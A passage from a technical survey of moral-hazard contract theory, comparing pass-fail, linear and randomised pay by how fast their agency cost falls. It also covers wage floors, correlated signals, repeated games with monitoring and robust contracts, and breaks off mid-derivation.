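For the widget worker, middle effort has the same pass rate as an even mix of low and high effort. Suppose his utility of money is V(1 − exp(−w/V)), where a lower V makes him more risk-averse. With V = 2, the first-best wages for low, middle and high effort are 0, 0.71 and 1.39. The mix averages 0.69, which is less than the middle wage, so linear pay can't obtain middle effort at the first-best cost. With V = 1.25, the wages are 0, 0.82 and 2.01. The mix then averages 1.01, which is more than the middle wage, so linear pay can obtain middle effort at that cost. A pass-fail contract approaches the first best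 in both cases, because it can stop rewarding him once his pass rate is clearly above 20%.

The advantage of pass-fail pay depends on the agent having finitely many actions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies people who label data for training language models and can choose any quality of work between 0 and 1. In this setting, the shortfall from the first best is of order 1/√(n log n) with pass-fail pay and 1/n with linear pay. The Fisher-information bound rules out any rate better than 1/n.

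*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also reports a better rate for linear pay in such a setting, but describes one advantage of a pass-fail test. If the principal rejects work whose estimated quality is more than a set distance from the target, she can be sure that the worker's choice stays within that distance, which linear pay does not guarantee.

### The cheapest contract on rich data

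The best contract, when not restricted to pass-fail, generally has more than two wages. With two actions, h′(v) again falls linearly as the likelihood ratio R rises, wherever the floor doesn't bind. Since R = exp(−nL), where L is the score, a small fall in L makes R many times larger when n is large. As the score falls from high values, the wage therefore stays almost flat and then drops steeply to the floor.

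For the agent with sixteen normal signals and a floor of −6.9, the cheapest contract pays the floor wage when the average signal is below about −0.05. Pay is about 11 at an average of 0, 15.3 at 0.1 and 15.9 at 0.2, and then levels off near 16.1.

Frick and colleagues prove that this drop becomes a single step as n grows. In the limit, the optimal contract gives the agent utility c(a*) if the score is above the deviation's expected score and pays the floor wage if it is below. With more actions, the limit still has two levels, and the cutoff for the hardest-to-detect deviation is still its expected score. The low wage can differ from the low wage in the simple pass-fail contract, which needn't be the floor wage. Both contracts achieve the same rate because an agent who works almost never gets the low wage.

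With sixteen signals, the agency cost is about 0.0011 under the optimal contract and 0.0012 under the best pass-fail contract. A seventeenth signal reduces the agency cost of the best pass-fail contract to about 0.0007. More generally, Frick and colleagues prove that for any fraction, however small, a principal with enough data gains more from increasing her signals by that fraction than from replacing the best pass-fail contract with the optimal one. She may well prefer the pass-fail contract anyway, because it is simpler to explain to the agent.

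### Small and moderate samples

An exponential rate describes what happens as n grows, but a principal has to write a contract for a particular n. Frick and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their theorem might matter only at unrealistically large n, where every reasonable contract is already close to the first best. They reply with the normal example, in which the lenient contract comes close to the first best at moderate n while linear pay is still clearly worse.

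That reply is convincing for signals as informative as those in the example. If working raises the mean signal by m instead of 1, every entry in the table comparing pass-fail and linear pay holds with nm² in place of n. With m = 0.1, the principal needs 1,600 signals to match the row for 16, and with 200 signals linear pay is still cheaper than the lenient test. The comparison depends on the product rn. In this example, the lenient test becomes cheaper than linear pay at some value of rn between 1 and 1.5, but the threshold will differ for agents with other costs and utilities.

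The rate also hides large differences between tests. With sixteen normal signals, a principal who allows 50% false positives can reduce false negatives to 0.003%. If she allows only 10%, false negatives rise to 0.33%, about a hundred times as many, though Stein's lemma assigns both tests the same rate. Strassen's refinement of the lemma explains the difference. It replaces the o(n) term with

−√n σ Φ⁻¹(ε) − ½ ln n + O(1),

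where σ is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio for one signal under the deviation, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and O(1) is a term that stays bounded. If ε is below 1/2, Φ⁻¹(ε) is negative, so a strict limit on false positives raises ln α by an amount that grows with √n.

Lungu and Kontoyiannis give an example with fifty pass/fail observations, each of which is bad with probability 0.6 after the deviation and 0.25 after the target. If the principal allows a 1.6% chance of a false positive (passing an agent who deviated), the smallest chance of a false negative (failing an agent who chose the target) is about one in a thousand, but the exponential rate alone gives one in a million. If she uses a more lenient test that fails the agent after thirty or more bad observations, false positives rise to 44% and false negatives fall to about 1.6 in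 ten million. The estimate from the rate alone is then about seven times too high, a much smaller error than under the first test.

*Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* uses convergence rates to study what an agent should learn about his past results. It warns that a rate ignores terms that depend on the details of the problem, so the rate's practical value has to be judged case by case. This is easy for a pass-fail contract. Once the principal has chosen a cutoff, she can calculate or simulate p* and each p(a) at her actual n, solve for the two wages, and compare their average with the cost of the best linear contract.

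## Adjusting for binding wage floors, small deviations and repeated choices

The exponential rate of the lenient pass-fail contract depends on four assumptions: pay can go low enough to leave the agent no rent, he has a few distinct actions, his signals are independent, and he chooses only once. If any of these fails, the best cutoff or form of pay may change.

### Wage floors that bind

Until now we have assumed a wage floor so low that an agent who shirked and always earned the lowest wage would prefer his outside option. This assumption may not hold if the law sets a minimum wage or forbids fines.

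Suppose the floor for the agent with effort cost 0.8 rises from −6.9 to 0. If he shirks and fails the test, he gets a utility of 0, the same as his outside option, and if he passes by luck, he gets more. To make him work, the principal must offer him at least the utility he would expect from shirking, so the chance of a false positive now gives him a rent.

The agency cost then has two parts. The risk premium is E[h(v)] − h(E[v]), as before, and depends mainly on false negatives. The cost of the rent is h(E[v]) minus the first-best cost, and depends on false positives. The table shows the best pass-fail contract with sixteen normal signals under three wage floors.

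| Wage floor | Cutoff for the average signal | Working agent fails | Shirking agent passes | Wage after a pass | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.9 | −0.035 | 0.002% | 56% | 16.1 | 0.0012 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.25% | 12% | 16.2 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 18.3 | 1.65 |

With a floor of 0, the cost of 1.65 consists of about 0.77 in rent and 0.88 in risk premium. The old cutoff of 0 would not work, because half of all shirkers would pass and no wage could make up for that.

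With a floor of −1, the principal can still hold the agent to his outside option, but only if no more than about 12% of shirkers pass. As data accumulate, she can keep that percentage fixed while the cutoff falls towards 0, so the cost eventually shrinks at the original rate. With a floor of 0, she has to keep reducing both kinds of error.

A cutoff of t makes false negatives fall at rate (1 − t)²/2 and false positives at rate t²/2. The slower of the two determines how fast the agency cost falls, so the best cutoff in the long run is t = 1/2, where both rates are 1/8. The rate without a binding floor was 1/2, so the principal needs about four times as much data. With 64 signals and a cutoff of 1/2, the agency cost is 0.0020, close to the 0.0018 she achieved with 16 signals and a cutoff of 0 when the floor was low.

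For general signals, Frick and colleagues show that the rate with two actions is the Chernoff distance between the target's distribution p* and the deviation's distribution p:

Ch(p, p*) = the smallest value, over all distributions f, of max{KL(f, p), KL(f, p*)}.

The best f is equally far from both distributions. The agent passes the matching test if his log-likelihood score is above zero. For the scans of careful and careless work, the rate drops from 3.2 to about 0.66.

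Adding more wage levels to a contract can't make it converge faster than the Chernoff rate. For the risk premium to shrink faster, pay would have to be nearly flat from a working agent's typical score down to zero. For the rent to shrink faster, pay would have to stay near the floor from a shirker's typical score up to zero. These conditions conflict because the agent would have to receive both the high wage and the floor wage at a score of zero.

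When there are several deviations, the principal needs the symmetric test only against the least costly action. That action's payoff determines the rent, and an agent paid the floor wage would strictly prefer that action to any other. The principal can use lenient tests against the other deviations. The overall rate is the smaller of the Chernoff distance for the least costly action and the smallest KL(a, a*) among the other deviations that cost less than the target.

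A binding floor therefore doesn't always slow convergence. Suppose the principal wants high effort from the widget worker. The Chernoff distance between low and high effort is 0.223, and KL(middle, high) is also 0.223. Middle effort already limited the rate to 0.223, so the floor doesn't change it.

A higher floor can also raise the first-best cost, and the agency cost doesn't include that increase. If the floor for the agent with effort cost 0.8 rises from 0 to 1, shirking gives him a utility of about 0.095 even when the principal sees it. She must then pay him 22.6 for effort instead of 16.1, and better monitoring can't recover any of the increase.

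### Small deviations

If a deviation lowers the mean of a normal signal by d, its KL divergence from the target is d²/2, so a deviation of 0.1 gives a rate of only 0.005. Frick and colleagues' theorem applies as long as there is a smallest deviation, however small it is. If the agent can vary his effort continuously, there is no smallest deviation, and neither the optimal contract nor the best pass-fail contract converges exponentially.

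Suppose the agent can choose any effort a between 0 and 1 at a cost of 0.8a, with n signals of mean a. The principal wants effort 1, and the floor is again −6.9. A pass-fail contract must do two things:

- To stop him from making no effort, the utility gap D between passing and failing must be at least about 0.8.
- To stop him from cutting effort slightly, D√n φ(z) must be at least 0.8, where the cutoff is z standard deviations below the average expected from effort 1 and φ is the standard normal density.

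With D near 0.8, the second condition requires φ(z) to be at least about 1/√n. The cutoff can't be too far below the expected average; otherwise a small cut in effort would hardly affect the agent's chance of passing. The largest permitted z grows only like √(log n). An agent who makes full effort fails with probability about φ(z)/z, so the agency cost is of order 1/√(n log n), as Liu and colleagues found for data labelling.

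Linear pay again does better than the best pass-fail contract. Ignoring the wage floor, the principal must pay 40 per unit of the average signal, up from 16.1 when the agent had only two actions, and the agency cost is 80/n. Multiplying the Fisher-information bound on the variance, 0.64/n, by half the curvature of h at 0.8 also gives 80/n, so with many signals no contract does much better than linear pay. At 100 signals, linear pay costs 0.80 more than the first best, and the best pass-fail contract costs 1.28 more. At 1,600 signals, the figures are 0.05 and 0.23.

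The ranking reverses if the agent can change effort only in steps of 0.1. With 1,600 signals, a pass-fail contract with a cutoff of 0.9 then has an agency cost of about 0.0008, compared with 0.035 for linear pay. The principal should therefore estimate d, the smallest cut in effort the agent can realistically make, and check whether nd²/2 is well above 1. It is 8 in this example, but with 100 signals it would be only 0.5, too little for a lenient test to separate neighbouring effort levels.

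### Correlated signals

Repeated measurements of the same action often share errors. If each signal depends on the one before it, the principal can still use a lenient pass-fail contract, but she has to recalculate the rate.

Frick and colleagues do this with a rate function, which measures how quickly an unusual average score becomes improbable as signals accumulate. The convergence rate is its value, for an agent who works, at the score a deviator would typically get. For signals that follow a Markov chain, this works out as

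the sum over x of π(x) KL(next signal after x under the deviation, next signal after x under the target),

where π(x) is the long-run frequency of signal x under the deviation. If the signals are independent, this is the usual KL(a, a*).

Suppose the normal signals keep their variance of 1 but neighbouring errors have correlation ρ, as in a standard autoregressive process. The rate changes from 1/2 to (1 − ρ)/(2(1 + ρ)). A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 1/6, so the principal needs three times as many signals. A correlation of −0.5 raises it to 3/2, because neighbouring errors then tend to cancel.

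Correlation can do more damage with pass/fail signals. Suppose the scanner repeats its previous result half the time and takes a fresh reading otherwise. The rate falls from 3.2 to about 0.58, even though half of the readings are still fresh. The original scanner was very informative because careful work rarely produced a bad scan. With repeated results, one bad scan is followed by another 50.5% of the time even if the worker was careful, so a run of bad scans is only slightly stronger evidence of careless work than a single one.

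A shared error that never averages out is even worse. If one miscalibration shifts all the signals by the same random amount, with variance 1/16, even unlimited signals are only as informative as sixteen independent ones. The score no longer settles on a single value for each action, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong and Aswani, 2026) studies a similar problem in control engineering. The agent influences a linear system over time, and the principal sees only the system's noisy output and sets pay using a hypothesis test on that output. Examples include a grid operator who pays a company to stabilise the power frequency, and a health insurer who wants a patient to keep exercising.

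### Several choices under one contract

Suppose the agent makes T choices, each producing n/T signals and carrying 1/T of the total effort cost, and the principal pays him once at the end. Frick and colleagues prove that if T stays fixed while n grows, the convergence rate is r/T, where r is the rate for a single choice. With four choices, the principal needs about four times as many signals in total to reduce the agency cost as much, because slacking on one choice affects only a quarter of them.

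The principal can reach this rate by setting lenient tests for each period and paying the high wage only if the agent passes them all. Once he fails one, the low wage is certain, so he stops working. The principal then loses some output, but a working agent fails so rarely that this loss shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the cost. The rate is the same whether or not the agent can see his past signals.

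One application Frick and colleagues suggest is software that tracks on-screen activity at very short intervals. The relevant quantity is the number of signals per choice, which may be in the thousands for an employee who reconsiders each morning how hard to work.

### Why linear pay can be optimal

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, study the other extreme, where each choice produces just one signal. Their agent works over many periods, watches his results as they come in, and is paid at the end. They find that the best contract is linear in the number of times each result occurs. This seems to conflict with the poor performance of linear pay when there are many signals about one action.

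Consider a worker whose daily effort costs him the equivalent of 5 in money. Each day produces a verdict that is good 90% of the time if he works and 10% of the time if he doesn't. His absolute risk aversion is 0.1 at every level of wealth. Under a one-day contract, the principal must pay him about 5.85 after a good verdict and charge him about 0.48 after a bad one. The average wage is 5.21, which includes a risk premium of 0.21.

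Suppose the contract runs for 100 days. Because the worker's risk aversion doesn't depend on his wealth and effort costs him money, his past earnings don't affect how he responds to today's incentives. The principal therefore faces the same problem each morning and solves it the same way. The worker's final pay is linear in the number of good and bad verdicts, at 5.85 times the good ones minus 0.48 times the bad ones. The premium is still 0.21 a day, however long the contract lasts.

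A single bonus for at least 80 good verdicts would not keep the worker working every day, because he can see how he is doing. If he works every day from the start, he will typically reach 80 around day 89 and then stop. After a bad enough start, he would give up early. Linear pay gives him the same reason to work every day, whatever has happened so far.

The two results therefore concern different kinds of data. If 100 verdicts all concern one action, each has to provide only a hundredth of the incentive, and a test on their total removes nearly all the risk. If each verdict concerns a different day's action, the incentive for that day has to come from that day's verdict.

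If the verdicts are hidden until the end, however, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) explain in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* that the principal in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model could approach the first best by counting results over the whole contract and harshly punishing a low count. The worker would never know whether he had already passed. So feedback matters a great deal when each choice produces one signal, but it hardly matters when there are only a few choices and each produces a lot of data.

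### Reviews in long relationships

A principal who deals with the same agent for years can reward good results with better terms in the future, rather than settling everything in one final payment. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983) and Radner (1985) showed that very patient parties can get close to the efficient outcome with a review strategy. The principal collects signals over a block of periods and compares the total with a cutoff. If the total falls short, she penalizes the agent in later periods.

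Patience here means a discount factor δ close to 1, where a payoff next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. A single period has weight 1 − δ in the agent's total payoff, so the relationship effectively lasts 1/(1 − δ) periods. At δ = 0.99, that is 100 periods.

Sugaya and Wolitzky give a rough calculation of how well reviews can work. A block can't be much longer than 1/(1 − δ) periods, or the agent will care too little about the result. The total number of good signals then has a standard deviation of order 1/√(1 − δ). If the cutoff is z standard deviations below the expected total, one period's effort decides the result with probability of order √(1 − δ) φ(z). Shirking for one period gains the agent something of order 1 − δ, so φ(z) has to be at least of order √(1 − δ). An agent who always works therefore fails with a probability of order

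√((1 − δ)/(−log(1 − δ))).

This is the result for continuous effort, with 1/(1 − δ) in place of n. The agent can shirk in any single period of a block, which changes the total very little, so the cutoff again can't be very lenient.

### Patience and detectability

One might hope that a cleverer scheme than a review would do better. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that applies to any equilibrium, whoever sees the signals. For any player and any deviation,

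average gain from deviating ≤ √[ (δ/(1 − δ)) × χ² × V ].

Here the gain is measured within a single period, χ² is the chi-squared divergence of one period's signals, and V is the variance of the player's per-period payoff in equilibrium. All three are averages over the relationship, with earlier periods counting more.

The proof starts with a single period, where deterring a deviation with gain g requires the player's future payoff to have a variance of at least ((1 − δ)/δ)² g²/χ². This follows from the same Cauchy-Schwarz step as in the static variance bound. Because the requirement must hold in every period, we can add up the required variances using the law of total variance, and their total can't exceed the variance available from the per-period payoffs. Jensen's inequality then turns the sum over periods into a statement about averages.

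Earlier bounds applied to one history at a time and allowed incentives to grow like 1/(1 − δ) instead of its square root. A relationship can provide very strong incentives in one period by making much of the future depend on what happens then, but it can't do this for every period at once.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 1 each if they cooperate and 0 each if they defect. A lone defector gets 2 and his victim gets −1. A separate signal shows each player's action correctly with probability π. The average payoff per player can't exceed

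1 − (1/5) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)²,

or 1/2 if that is larger. At δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.997 if the signals are right 90% of the time and 0.87 if they are right 60% of the time. If they are right only 51% of the time, the players need a discount factor of about 0.999 for the limit to reach 0.87 again.

The bound rules out cooperation when χ² is much smaller than 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse. If everyone sees a separate signal of each player's action and χ² is much larger than 1 − δ, the players can achieve almost any payoffs that improve on those from playing the game once. This result also requires that no signal be too rare relative to 1 − δ, because incentives that rely on very rare signals need very large swings in future payoffs, as in Mirrlees's contract.

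This also explains what happens when players act more often. If the time between actions halves, 1 − δ roughly halves. With the usual continuous-time noise, χ² halves too, because each period reveals less. Their ratio stays the same, so dividing the relationship into shorter periods does not by itself make the players more patient relative to how much each period reveals.

### A speed limit on convergence

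In *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, Hörner and Takahashi (2016) found that the remaining inefficiency disappears at a rate of √(1 − δ) as the players become more patient. This rate applies when everyone sees the same imperfect signals and each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could force on him. Hörner and Takahashi left open whether strategies based on private information could give a faster rate.

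Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games*, showed that, at least with finitely many signals, essentially only very patient players can get payoffs close to an efficient outcome that they wouldn't choose in a single round. To get such payoffs, they must play the efficient actions almost all the time, even after bad signals. Future play therefore hardly depends on the signals, and only very patient players would respond to such small differences.

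The 2025 article sharpens the result and separates two cases:

- With finitely many actions, the set of possible payoffs has corners, and even a small punishment near a corner wastes something. The inefficiency is of order √(1 − δ) if the players see the signals. If only a mediator sees them, it can fall by at most a factor of order √(−log(1 − δ)), and a review strategy achieves this in one version of the prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.9999, √(−log(1 − δ)) is about 3.
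- If the edge of the payoff set is smoothly curved, small transfers from one party to the other waste almost nothing. The inefficiency is then of order 1 − δ whether or not the players see the signals. In a class of principal-agent models, hiding them doesn't even change the leading term.

A patient principal who can adjust the agent's future terms therefore gains little by withholding information from him. She gains much more from secrecy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because there she pays only once and can't spread rewards over time.

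It is less clear whether normally distributed signals are covered. The 2022 draft excluded them and suggested that tests on extreme signals might converge faster. The 2025 article requires the likelihood ratio to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and lists signals with normal noise as an example. But if a deviation shifts the mean by 1, the ratio is exp(1/2 − x), which is log-normally distributed and has much heavier tails than the condition allows. It therefore still seems to be an open question whether tests on extreme signals would converge faster when signals are normal.

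For extremely patient players, the quality of a signal can matter more than how often it arrives. Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, compare a signal that arrives every period with a more informative one that arrives only occasionally. In the limit as δ approaches 1, the occasional signal supports at least as many outcomes, because the players can wait through the periods without news. At a fixed δ, it may support less cooperation. If the signal arrives in one period in a hundred, the χ² per period is a hundredth of what it would be if the same signal arrived every period, and the players have to be correspondingly more patient.

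### Large groups

When many agents share a monitoring system, the same information has to provide incentives for all of them. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, start with a public signal that shows only whether everyone cooperated. Without noise, this one bit can support cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection always changes it. But if each player defects by accident 1% of the time, the chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 does so is about 0.004%, so the signal almost always shows a defection, whatever any one player does.

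They measure information by channel capacity C, the most the signal can reveal per period about all the players' individual results. With N players and a fixed minimum of independent noise in each player's result, cooperation is impossible if C/N is much smaller than 1 − δ. The proof combines the 2023 bound with the fact that information about independent results adds up across players, so one signal can't be highly informative about every player unless C is large.

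If the only signal is a market price or a team's total output, C stays bounded as the group grows, so 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to N for the players to cooperate. A principal can avoid this with random audits. If she reveals each player's result with a fixed probability every period, C grows in proportion to N. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits support cooperation if C/N is large relative to (1 − δ) log N, so the necessary condition is tight up to a factor of log N.

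More information doesn't help much if the group relies on collective punishment. Suppose all players are punished when the number of good results falls below some cutoff. In a large group, the chance that one player's result decides whether the group is punished is tiny compared with the chance that the group is punished when no one has deviated, unless the cutoff is so low that both chances are exponentially small. The punishment then has to be enormous, which is possible only if 1/(1 − δ) grows exponentially with N. Large cartels seem to avoid this kind of punishment. The federation of Quebec maple syrup producers has more than 7,000 members and monitors their individual sales. It can impound the syrup of a member who breaks the rules, without starting a price war that would hurt everyone.

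## Deciding whether to add random signals

A randomising signal, such as a coin toss written into the contract, gives no information about the agent's behaviour, because its distribution is the same whatever the agent does. This distinguishes it from random audits, which support cooperation in large groups because each audit reveals something about a player's behaviour. Adding a randomising signal costs the principal almost nothing, so she needs to know when pay should depend on it.

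Suppose the coin toss gives result z with probability g(z), independently of the monitoring data x. The probability of seeing both is p(x | a)g(z), and for any deviation a

p(x | a)g(z) / [p(x | a*)g(z)] = p(x | a) / p(x | a*).

Adding the coin toss leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, and therefore the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. It does not affect the mixture test either, because a mixture of other actions reproduces p(x | a*)g(z) if and only if it reproduces p(x | a*).

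A coin toss adds no information only if it is independent of the other signals. The weather, like a coin toss, has the same distribution whatever a farm worker does, but it affects his harvest, so a record of it gives information about whether he worked. If his output is a normal signal with variance 1 and half of that variance comes from the weather, recording the weather raises the KL divergence between working and shirking from 1/2 to 1.

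### The case against random pay

Suppose a contract gives the agent utility v(x, z) from his pay. Let v̄(x) be the average of v(x, z) over the results of the coin toss. The principal can drop the coin and pay the sure wage h(v̄(x)) instead. The agent's payoff is his utility from money minus his effort cost, so his average payoff from every action stays the same. He still accepts the contract and still chooses a*. The sure wage is above the floor if all the random wages were, and because h is convex it costs no more:

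h(v̄(x)) ≤ E[h(v(x, z)) | x].

When the agent's effort cost is 0.8 and the verdict is right 90% of the time, he gets utility 0.9 from a wage of 23.0 after a good verdict. If the principal instead tosses a coin to decide whether he gets utility 0.95 or 0.85, the wages are 30.0 and 19.0, which average 24.5. Because he gets a good verdict 90% of the time when he works, the coin toss adds about 1.3 to her average wage bill. It has no effect on his behaviour.

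Kadan and colleagues extend the argument to rewards of several kinds, such as cash and a better office. They show that after each signal an optimal contract must deliver the agent's utility in the cheapest way. A sure reward is at least as cheap as a lottery if:

- the agent's utility is concave in the rewards and separable from his effort;
- the principal's losses are convex in the rewards;
- there are no gaps between the possible rewards;
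- whenever a change of reward would make the agent worse off, she can bring him down to the same utility in a way that saves her money.

The argument also assumes that the principal has a fixed target, knows every action open to the agent, can use any form of pay and can prove what the signals were. Random pay can help when one of these conditions fails.

### Gaps in the possible rewards

Suppose each unit of money is worth 0.02 to an agent up to a wage of 10, and 0.08 between 10 and 20, perhaps because he is saving for a deposit on a house. A sure wage of 13.75 gives him utility 0.5. A fair coin toss between 0 and 20 gives him the same average utility and costs 10 on average. Lotteries in effect replace h, the wage needed to provide each level of utility, with the highest convex curve that lies nowhere above it. The usual theory then applies to that curve.

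*Loss Aversion, Moral Hazard, and Stochastic Contracts* considers an agent who dislikes a loss more than he likes an equal gain. The optimal random contract always pays him the high wage after a good signal and pays it with some probability after a bad one. He therefore receives the low wage less often, as he would under a lenient cutoff.

Adding a random signal can help the principal when a reward can't be divided. In an example from Kadan and colleagues, the agent chooses his probability of success a, up to 0.5, at a cost of a²/2. Success is worth 1 to the principal, and the only reward she can give is a promotion. Suppose the promotion is worth 0.5 to him and costs her 1. If she promotes him after every success, he chooses a = 0.5 and she earns nothing, because each promotion costs her as much as the success brings in. If she instead tosses a coin after each success and promotes him only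 if it lands heads, he chooses a = 0.25 and she earns 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

If she can also pay cash after a success, she should set the bonuses so that the agent's marginal utility of money is the same whichever way the coin lands. In a variant where a bonus of m gives the agent utility 2√m if he is promoted and √m if he isn't, his bonus should be four times as large if he is promoted.

Signals can also come in coarse steps. Take the earlier worker with three scans, and suppose the wage floor is −3. Failing him after two bad scans has an agency cost of 0.008. Failing him only after three would have a lower agency cost, but the low wage would have to be −5.7, which is below the floor. The principal can instead toss a coin to decide whether to fail him when exactly two scans are bad. A careless worker then fails 70% of the time, the low wage is −2.9 and the agency cost is 0.0057.

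A third wage lowers the agency cost further, to 0.0045. The principal pays 2.6 after exactly two bad scans, which gives the worker the same average utility as the coin toss. The coin toss therefore helps only a principal who is limited to two wages.

When the data are continuous, a contract doesn't need added random signals, even if rewards come only in discrete amounts. Kadan and colleagues prove that every random contract has a deterministic counterpart that gives both parties the same average payoffs from every action, provided that no single signal value has positive probability, there are finitely many actions, and the set of rewards is fixed and bounded. Fine details of the data, such as a distant decimal place, can supply the randomness instead.

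### Whether a best contract exists

Random contracts are also useful in proofs that a best contract exists. In one sequence of contracts, for example, the nth contract pays 20 if the nth decimal place of the signal is odd and 10 if it is even. For most signals, the wage keeps switching between 10 and 20 as n grows, so the sequence has no deterministic limit. But the parties' average payoffs approach those from a coin toss between 10 and 20. If contracts can include coin tosses, sequences like this have a limit, which Kadan and colleagues use to prove that a best contract exists. Where the case against random pay applies, a deterministic contract is also optimal.

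In *Randomisation with moral hazard*, Kršek and Possamaï (2023) use a related idea for an agent who works continuously until a fixed date. The usual method requires a smooth solution to a difficult partial differential equation. Limits on pay, such as a rule that the agent can't be paid more than the project is worth, make it even harder to show that such a solution exists. Kršek and Possamaï instead let the agent randomise over his actions, and prove that under certain conditions a best contract exists even with such limits. Their proof uses a weaker version of the problem, which matches the original if the original already contains enough randomness.

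### Effort that changes the agent's attitude to risk

Gjesdal (1982), in *Information and Incentives*, gave an early example in which random pay helps. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, note that in models like Gjesdal's, with one task and no restriction on the form of pay, random pay can help only if the agent's tolerance for risk varies with his effort. If he is risk-averse only when he shirks, random pay makes shirking less attractive without making work less attractive.

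For instance, suppose a wage w gives the agent utility √w if he shirks and 0.4w if he works, and his outside option is worth 1.6. With a flat wage of 4, he gets 2 from shirking and 1.6 from working, so he shirks. With a coin toss between 0 and 8, he gets about 1.41 from shirking and still gets 1.6 from working, so he works. The principal pays 4 on average, which is the first-best cost, even though she has no data on his effort. The mixture test doesn't rule this out because it assumes separable utility. But an employer will rarely know enough about how effort affects a worker's tolerance for risk to rely on this.

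The principal can also toss a coin before the agent acts to decide which action to ask for. Suppose she can observe the effort of the agent with effort cost 0.8, and that effort is worth 12 to her. She would have to pay him 16.1 to work, so she would normally do without his effort. But she can offer a flat wage of 5.1 and toss a coin to decide whether he has to work. The wage gives him utility 0.4, equal to his average effort cost, so he is willing to accept. She earns 6 − 5.1 = 0.9 on average, provided he can't quit after losing the toss.

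Arya, Young and Fellingham (1993) find in *Preference representation and randomization in principal-agent contracts* that optimal contracts often require this "ex ante" randomisation when the agent has constant absolute risk aversion and separable utility, as this one does. But if the principal wants the same action whichever way the coin lands, she can average the contracts as before, so the coin toss is again useless.

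### Evaluations that nobody else can check

If only the principal sees the evaluation of the agent's work, she is tempted to save money by reporting a bad one, unless an outsider receives whatever the agent loses. Lang (2023) shows that random pay can provide incentives without payments to outsiders, because a risk-averse agent prefers a sure wage to a lottery with the same average, while a risk-neutral principal is indifferent between paying them.

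With the 90% verdict, the principal can pay 23.0 after a good report and toss a coin to decide whether to pay −7.9 or 53.9 after a bad one. She pays 23.0 on average either way, so she has no reason to lie. The agent's average utility after each report is the same as in the original contract. The average wage is higher than the 20.6 she would pay if a court could verify the verdict, and someone still has to verify the coin toss.

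### Hiding the pay formula

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would study all of it. Ederer and colleagues analyse this idea with an agent who has two tasks. Extra effort on one task costs him λ times as much as extra effort on the other, and only he knows which is harder for him. The principal wants effort on both tasks, and pay must be linear in the two measured results.

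If the agent knows the formula, the principal can't get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. An agent will work on his harder task only if it pays λ times as much as his easier one. But that contract pays more for the task the other type finds easier, so an agent of that type would also want it and would put all his effort into that task.

Under their opaque contract, the principal commits to a coin toss whose result the agent learns only after he has acted. One result pays β per unit on the first task and kβ on the second, and the other result reverses the rates, with k below 1. An agent who neglects a task is now gambling on the coin toss, and he can insure himself by evening out his efforts. If he works on both tasks, the gap between his efforts is

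ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k)),

where r is his absolute risk aversion. With λ = 1.1, r = β = 1 and k = 0, he exerts 0.28 on the easier task and 0.18 on the harder one. A known formula that paid equally for both tasks, and induced effort with the same total cost, would get 0.48 on the easier task and nothing on the harder one.

The opaque contract exposes the agent to more risk. If the noise in each measure has variance σ² and the two errors are uncorrelated, compensating him for this noise costs 0.5σ², compared with 0.23σ² under the known formula. The coin toss adds only about 0.001 to the cost. Opacity is therefore most attractive if the measures have little noise or highly correlated noise, the agent is quite risk-averse, and he only weakly prefers one task to the other. A known formula is better if the principal knows which task he prefers, if he is too tolerant of risk to balance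 his efforts, or if she cares too little about balance.

These results depend on the restriction to linear pay. Ederer and colleagues point out that a principal free to use any formula could replace the coin toss with a known nonlinear formula that gives the agent the same incentives for less money. They defend the coin toss because the nonlinear formula would be complicated to describe and hard for the agent to understand.

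### Actions the principal doesn't know about

Suppose the principal knows of one productive action, with average output 1 and cost c, and suspects that the agent has others. Both parties are risk-neutral and wages can't be negative. The principal judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest average profit she could make whatever other actions the agent might have. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a contract that pays the agent some fixed share α of output has the best guarantee among contracts without coin tosses.

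The agent can always get α − c from the known action. Any action he prefers must give him at least as much, so its average output e satisfies αe ≥ α − c. The principal keeps (1 − α)e, which is at least

(1 − α)(1 − c/α).

The guarantee is highest when α = √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². With c = 0.25, she gives the agent half the output and can be sure of 0.25. The worst case is that he also has a costless action with average output 0.5.

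*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the principal can do better by drawing the agent's share at random. The agent learns his share before he acts, so he has no gamble to insure against, unlike an agent who faces a hidden formula. The draw helps because the set of actions available to the agent must be the same for every share she might draw, and the worst set for one share is not the worst for another.

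Let e(t) be the average output he chooses when his share is t. As his share rises, his payoff rises at rate e(t). His payoff at a share of zero can't be positive, so at share α it is at most the integral of e(t) from 0 to α. It must also be at least α − c, because the known action is still available. Hence

∫₀^α e(t) dt ≥ α − c.

Now suppose the principal draws t between 0 and some maximum α*, with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 − t). She keeps 1 − t of the output, so the two factors cancel, and her average profit is

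∫₀^α* e(t) dt / (−ln(1 − α*)) ≥ (α* − c) / (−ln(1 − α*)).

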